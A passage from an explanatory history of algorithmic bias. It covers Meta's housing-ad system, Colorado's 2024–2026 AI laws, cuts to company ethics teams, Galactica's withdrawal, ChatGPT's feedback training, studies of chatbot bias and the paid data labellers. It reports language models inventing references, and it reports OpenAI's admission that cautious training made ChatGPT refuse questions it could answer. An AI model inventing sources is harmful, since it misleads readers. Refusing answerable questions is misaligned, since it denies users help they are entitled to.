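The system did what the settlement required. Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical adverts, one with the system switched on and one without. In all 18 comparisons, racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But with the system on, the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost the advertiser 12% more per person reached. With an advert for a hair product, both of the groups compared lost exposure in four cases out of six. Equalising exposure by showing housing adverts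 to fewer people is bad for anyone looking for a flat. It was also avoidable, since the researchers usually reached more people in every group, for less money, by splitting the budget equally between groups.

Meta had also volunteered to use the system for job and credit adverts, where no settlement required it. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advert as one of these, its racial variance stayed above 10%, close to the result without the system. The size of the gap is uncertain, because they tested only one advert, repeated on three audiences, and had to estimate Meta's baseline from outside the company. Still, the contrast with adverts covered by a settlement suggests that much of the system's effect came from the legal target. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought cases against the company, told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias was "a question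 of will" and had never been one of feasibility.

### Federal retreat and the Colorado law

President Biden made parts of the Blueprint binding on federal agencies. His executive order of October 2023 directed them to tackle algorithmic discrimination, and instructions issued in March 2024 required them to test AI that affected people's rights or stop using it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In April 2025 he also told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that burden one group more than another, regardless of intent. Developers rarely intend their software to discriminate, so this greatly weakened federal action against biased software.

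In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination. The act defined the term in much the same words as the Blueprint, with "unlawful" in place of "unjustified". It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Legislators postponed the act before it took effect.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's law, on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects. This worry has some merit if a law requires equal selection rates, because an error-free tool can fail that test, but Colorado's required reasonable care, not equal rates. Correcting a bias can also make a program's choices more accurate, as it did in the health-care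 case.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI act on 27 April 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued that month, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The state then replaced the act with SB 26-189, which passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains.

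The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists the duties that remain. A business must tell people when such software materially influences a decision about their job, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. They can have factual errors in their data corrected and ask for a "meaningful" human review. The attorney general enforces the law but, until 2030, must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before acting. People who believe they have suffered discrimination must still sue under older statutes.

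Colorado kept the Blueprint's provisions for notice, explanation and human review, but gave up on prevention. This is a serious loss, because discrimination by software usually shows up only when many decisions are compared. A rejected tenant can learn from an explanation that the program used her income and rental history, and can correct a wrong figure, but she can't learn that it rejects Black applicants twice as often as white applicants with the same record. Human review isn't a reliable remedy either, since the doctors who reviewed the health-care program's choices barely changed the racial mix.

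In *A view from DC* on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compared Colorado's SB 26-189 with new Californian rules. Colorado's law was still due to apply from 1 January 2027, the day California's rules take effect. California's rules let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human, with exceptions. They cover only software that substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's law also covers software that assists it. The xAI suit leaves some doubt about Colorado's date. In May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the suit could delay the new law. In October Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was continuing and enforcement was suspended.

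The state has kept preparing anyway. Its attorney general issued draft rules in October and promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a promise is not binding and asked for a grace period of at least a year. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described a federal proposal in July that still cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination two months after the ban was repealed.

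### The company teams

Because there was so little binding law, companies' own staff did much of the work of finding bias, and in the autumn of 2022 several companies were cutting those staff. The best-known group was Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team, which was unrelated to Facebook's owner, Meta. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who had previously run an auditing company, led the team.

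In 2020 users noticed that Twitter's automatic photo cropping seemed to keep white faces more often. Twitter's researchers paired pictures of people from different groups and recorded whose face the program kept. The results, published in May 2021, departed from an even split by 8% in favour of women over men and by 4% in favour of white people over Black people. The gaps were modest, but the team concluded that users could crop their own pictures, and Twitter began showing most photographs in full on its phone app. This was in line with the Blueprint's later recommendation that developers reconsider whether they needed a system at all.

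That August, Twitter released the cropping code and offered prizes to outsiders who found further harms, in what it called the first algorithmic bias bounty. The winner, a graduate student named Bogdan Kulynych, gradually altered artificial faces and found that the program favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned versions. In October 2021, Twitter published a study comparing political posts in its ranked timeline with those in the unranked timeline it had kept for a control group of nearly two million accounts. In six of seven countries, ranking amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the left, and Twitter admitted that it didn't know why.

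Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022. On 4 November he dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees, including Chowdhury and nearly all of her team.

In September 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who looked for possible harms in new products. Meta said that most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 people in 2020. According to the newsletter Platformer, a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with seven, weeks before Microsoft's partner OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Microsoft dismissed those seven in March 2023. An executive had told the team that senior management wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the internal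 rules that the Ethics and Society team had helped product designers to apply.

The whole industry was shedding staff, so these cuts don't prove that the companies had turned against ethics. But they do show how vulnerable ethics teams are to layoffs. These teams succeed mostly by preventing harm, which brings in no revenue, and their advice tends to slow down products that make money.

Yet outsiders could not easily have replaced these teams. The political study depended on a control group that only Twitter had. The researchers who tested Meta's housing adverts had to buy adverts and infer the rest. An internal team can see the data and change a product before release, but management decides whether the team may publish its findings, as Timnit Gebru had discovered at Google, and whether to keep the team at all.

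### The promises of 2026

Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have now agreed with the White House to have new internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December, Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). Microsoft is not among them. SpaceX now owns xAI, which includes the former Twitter. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

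An outside auditor should be harder to silence than an employee, but this depends on who pays the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see. The settlement with Meta also required an outside reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the firm, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and the firm worked from summary figures that Meta supplied, as Imana and colleagues point out. The firm could check the arithmetic but could do little to check the data. It also received no information on costs, so it couldn't have found that the adverts had become more expensive.

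The announced commitments are to safety teams, whose work is not guaranteed to include fairness. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could include tests for discrimination. That seems unlikely, because the administration has told its agencies to give disparate impact low priority and has attacked Colorado for banning algorithmic discrimination.

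## Galactica withdrawn and ChatGPT launched, November and December 2022

Meta released a public demo of a language model called Galactica on 15 November 2022, two months after news broke that the company had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Both programs wrote falsehoods in confident prose. Meta withdrew its demo on the third day, while ChatGPT passed a million users within a week.

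### Galactica

Meta built Galactica for scientists, who can't keep up with the papers in their fields. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) promised a "new interface for science" that would store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge. The largest version had 120 billion parameters. Galactica's training data contained 106 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 83% of them from 48 million papers.

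Galactica's team selected its sources instead of scraping the web at large, much as "Stochastic Parrots" had recommended, and the model picked up fewer stereotypes than GPT-3. On a test that pairs a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, Galactica favoured the more stereotyped sentence in 60.5% of pairs and GPT-3 in 67.2%. An unbiased model would score 50%. On sexual orientation, though, Galactica scored 77.4%, slightly worse than GPT-3.

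Galactica invented references despite its carefully selected training data. A search engine looks through a stored list, so it can return the wrong paper but not a nonexistent one. Galactica predicted a likely title and author piece by piece, as it did with all its text, so the result might not match any real paper. Still, when Taylor and colleagues removed citations from real papers, the largest version of Galactica restored the right one 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search tool they tried.

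Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, received such references when he tested Galactica, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). He feared that they would end up in real submissions and spread from paper to paper. The psychologist Gary Marcus judged that 85% of Galactica's encyclopedia entry about him was false. Emily Bender repeated her argument that language models learn only the form of text.

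Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, compared Galactica to a driving assistant, which helps a driver who stays in charge. The comparison is too generous, because a driver can see the car drifting, but a reader has to look up a reference to discover that it's fake. After Meta took the demo offline, LeCun complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it", according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023).

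A year later, Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, said that his team of eight had been overstretched and had released "a base model without checks" (quoted by the programmer Willison, 2023). A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training in how to answer people. The page carried four disclaimers about invented content. The team had hoped to collect scientists' questions for later training with human feedback, which OpenAI completed before it launched ChatGPT.

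### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

OpenAI built ChatGPT by further training a model from the GPT-3.5 series, the successors to GPT-3. According to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate the assistant. Trainers then ranked several alternative replies to the same message from best to worst.

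OpenAI used the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. In the standard version of this method, the scores of two replies, A and B, predict which one a rater would prefer:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the rankings. In the last step, reinforcement learning, ChatGPT writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

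A high score doesn't guarantee a true reply. OpenAI admitted that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. The written demonstrations could also mislead the model. If a trainer writes down the date of a battle and the model never learned that date, it may learn to state dates confidently even when it doesn't know them.

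### Refusals and learned associations

This training can teach a model to refuse openly biased requests. If trainers rank a refusal above an answer when someone asks which race is cleverest, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. But the reward depends only on the reply, so the associations the model learned from web text stay in its parameters, and training weakens them only where they lead to replies that score badly.

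Earlier OpenAI research had pointed to this problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the model on which ChatGPT's training was based. One test used 120 pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun, such as a mechanic telling a customer that "he" or "she" had finished a repair, and measured how evenly the model divided its probability between the two sentences. On this test, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.

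In December 2022 Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, asked ChatGPT to write code that judged whether someone would be a good scientist based on their race and gender. The code approved only white men, The Story Exchange reported. Piantadosi had specified the two traits, but the preference for white men came from the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advised him to press the "thumbs down" button. ChatGPT was already rejecting direct questions about hiring scientists by race and gender, and OpenAI soon fixed the code example too, according to AI Snake Oil's *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias*. Such a fix, like the words OpenAI had added to DALL-E 2 prompts, covers only the cases someone has noticed.

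### Measuring the bias

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind AI Snake Oil, ran a more systematic test in 2023. They used sentences such as "The lawyer hired the assistant because she needed help with many pending cases" and asked who needed help. The answer is the lawyer, whatever the pronoun. The pronoun matched the job's usual gender in the American workforce in half of the sentences and not in the others.

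| | Wrong when the pronoun fits the stereotype | Wrong when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 26% |

Narayanan and Kapoor called GPT-4's improvement marginal because it made errors 3.2 times as often on the second kind of sentence, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-3.5. However, the gap between error rates on the two kinds of sentence shrank from 22 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 18 for GPT-4. The researchers also required one-word answers, which may have exaggerated the bias by preventing the models from answering that a sentence was unclear. The test didn't measure how often users encountered such errors.

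*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), studied how a user's name, which ChatGPT can remember, affects answers in ordinary use. The researchers had six models answer 1.1 million opening messages from real conversations, covering 66 tasks, under different names. One user had asked for simple "ece" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Answers were more likely to be about early childhood education when the user was called Ashley, and about engineering when the user was called Anthony. The difference vanished when the researchers changed "5 simple projects" to "some simple projects".

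GPT-4o then judged pairs of replies for harmful stereotypes without being shown which name went with which reply. Because replies also vary by chance, Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the share of pairs that reversed a stereotype from the share that fit it. If Ashley and Anthony were each equally likely to get either kind of project, both shares would be 25% and the result would be zero. The result for gender was below 0.1% for every model across random English messages. It was highest for story-writing, where GPT-3.5 exceeded 2%. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers. Reinforcement learning made the bias roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the four models they compared before and after it.

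This is good evidence that feedback training reduces stereotyping in replies, and it doesn't contradict the InstructGPT result, which was based on the model's underlying probabilities. But OpenAI judged its own products, using private data and its own model. Human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o about gender (correlation 0.86), but much less about stereotypes of Hispanic users (0.34), so the racial results are less reliable. The method also misses any bias triggered by how people write instead of by their names.

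Eloundou and colleagues studied how fairly a chatbot treats its users, but not how fairly it judges other people at a user's request. Jiafu An and three colleagues examined the second question in a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus*. They had several language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names and qualifications. Women received higher scores than similarly qualified men, and Black men received lower ones. At a typical cut-off, the bias would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. The effect on one applicant is small, but it is an allocative harm and recurs in every company that uses the same model. The higher scores for women also suggest that the models don't simply repeat old stereotypes about work.

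### The workers who labelled harmful text

ChatGPT's safeguards also depended on people who read the material OpenAI wanted to keep out. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that, starting in November 2021, OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Kenya. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that it later built into ChatGPT.

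OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama said that workers could earn up to $3.74 and that its fee also covered overheads. Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. The pay figures are well supported, because Perrigo checked payslips and internal documents. The evidence of psychological harm comes from four interviews, but all four workers described lasting distress and said the counselling was rare and unhelpful.

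OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for wages and mental health care. But OpenAI chose the material and agreed the price, so it could have made proper care a condition of the contract. Sama ended the work eight months early, in February 2022, after a dispute over a separate request for violent and sexual images. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects and some lost their jobs.

### Why ChatGPT stayed online

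ChatGPT invented references too. Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, found that 36% of GPT-3.5's references and 5.4% of GPT-4's were fictional. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica had invented less than other models. Nobody seems to have compared Galactica directly with ChatGPT, but there is little reason to think ChatGPT stayed online because it was more truthful.

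The difference in purpose explains more. A false reference defeats the point of a scientific tool, and Galactica's critics objected mainly to what it would do to science. People also used ChatGPT for poems, emails and code, where an invented fact often does no harm or is soon noticed. The companies also made different claims. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" and put false answers first in its list of limitations. Meta included disclaimers with Galactica but also promised a new interface for science. Pineau conceded that the gap between expectations and the research "was too big".

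Feedback training explains another part of the contrast between Galactica and ChatGPT. Users got Galactica to write articles on the benefits of eating crushed glass, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse that kind of request. The training made ChatGPT less embarrassing to OpenAI but no more reliable about facts.

LeCun blamed the hostile response to Galactica. When Meta made researchers apply for access to its next model, Llama, he said that people had thrown "vitriol at our face." Meta's reputation may well have sharpened the criticism, but ChatGPT met similar complaints and OpenAI kept it running. Meta was giving up a small research project, whereas OpenAI wanted users' feedback for a system it meant to keep improving. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* suggested that the disbanded Responsible Innovation team might have prevented the mistake.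 Taylor's account only partly supports this. His team had foreseen the criticism, so it needed someone with the time and authority to delay the launch more than it needed a warning.

### The dispute with AI safety

On the day ChatGPT launched, Wired published Timnit Gebru's essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of its members regard extinction caused by AI as the world's most pressing problem. Gebru argued that the movement's donors had created "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of preventing extinction. OpenAI was founded in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges and a mission to make advanced AI benefit humanity, but its release of GPT-3 set off a contest to build larger models. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had raised $704 million,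 most of it, she wrote, from billionaires in the movement. One of them was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had just collapsed. Gebru preferred projects such as Te Hiku Media, which builds Māori language technology under a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit first from their data.

Gebru was right that money shapes research, and that people worried about extinction helped found and fund leading developers. But her examples don't show that effective altruism caused the race to build language models. She cited Galactica, which came from Meta, where LeCun dismissed fears of extinction. Google had built LaMDA for commercial reasons. Companies would probably have competed without effective altruists, though perhaps more slowly.

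A member reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader dismissed such articles as bad-faith attacks. Another agreed that existing systems were hurting marginalised people but disputed Gebru's belief that investors had captured safety research. This reader argued that the best way to prove her wrong was to work on the harms she cared about, including carbon emissions and the exploitation of data workers.

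Safety researchers had already contributed to work on bias. Learning from human preferences came partly from a 2017 project by OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei. They wanted to train systems towards goals that nobody can write down exactly. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person choose between pairs of short clips about 900 times. The same method later reduced stereotyping in OpenAI's chatbots. It also supports part of Gebru's case, because it turned an erratic text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted.

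In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI announced a contest for feedback on the system's failures. It credited part of the idea to work by Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and others for the Algorithmic Justice League on bounties for algorithmic harms, and also pointed to Twitter's bias bounty.

Such exchanges remain rare in research papers, as does open conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model classify 3,536 ethics and safety papers, published up to July 2025, by how they treated the other field. Only 32 were confrontational, 59 tried to connect the fields, and 72 acknowledged the other field without engaging much with it. The remaining 95.4% ignored it. That figure probably exaggerates the divide, since a paper on mortgage data may have no reason to discuss extinction. Ethics papers were more often confrontational, and safety papers more often tried to connect the fields. Papers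 in both fields raised concerns about opaque systems, results that others couldn't reproduce, and weak governance.

The existing cooperation between the two fields depends on few people. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the fields. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors from their network, the share of collaborations within one group rose from 83% to about 90%. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers had used key terms from both fields, so many researchers already work on both sets of problems, though seldom with people from the other field.
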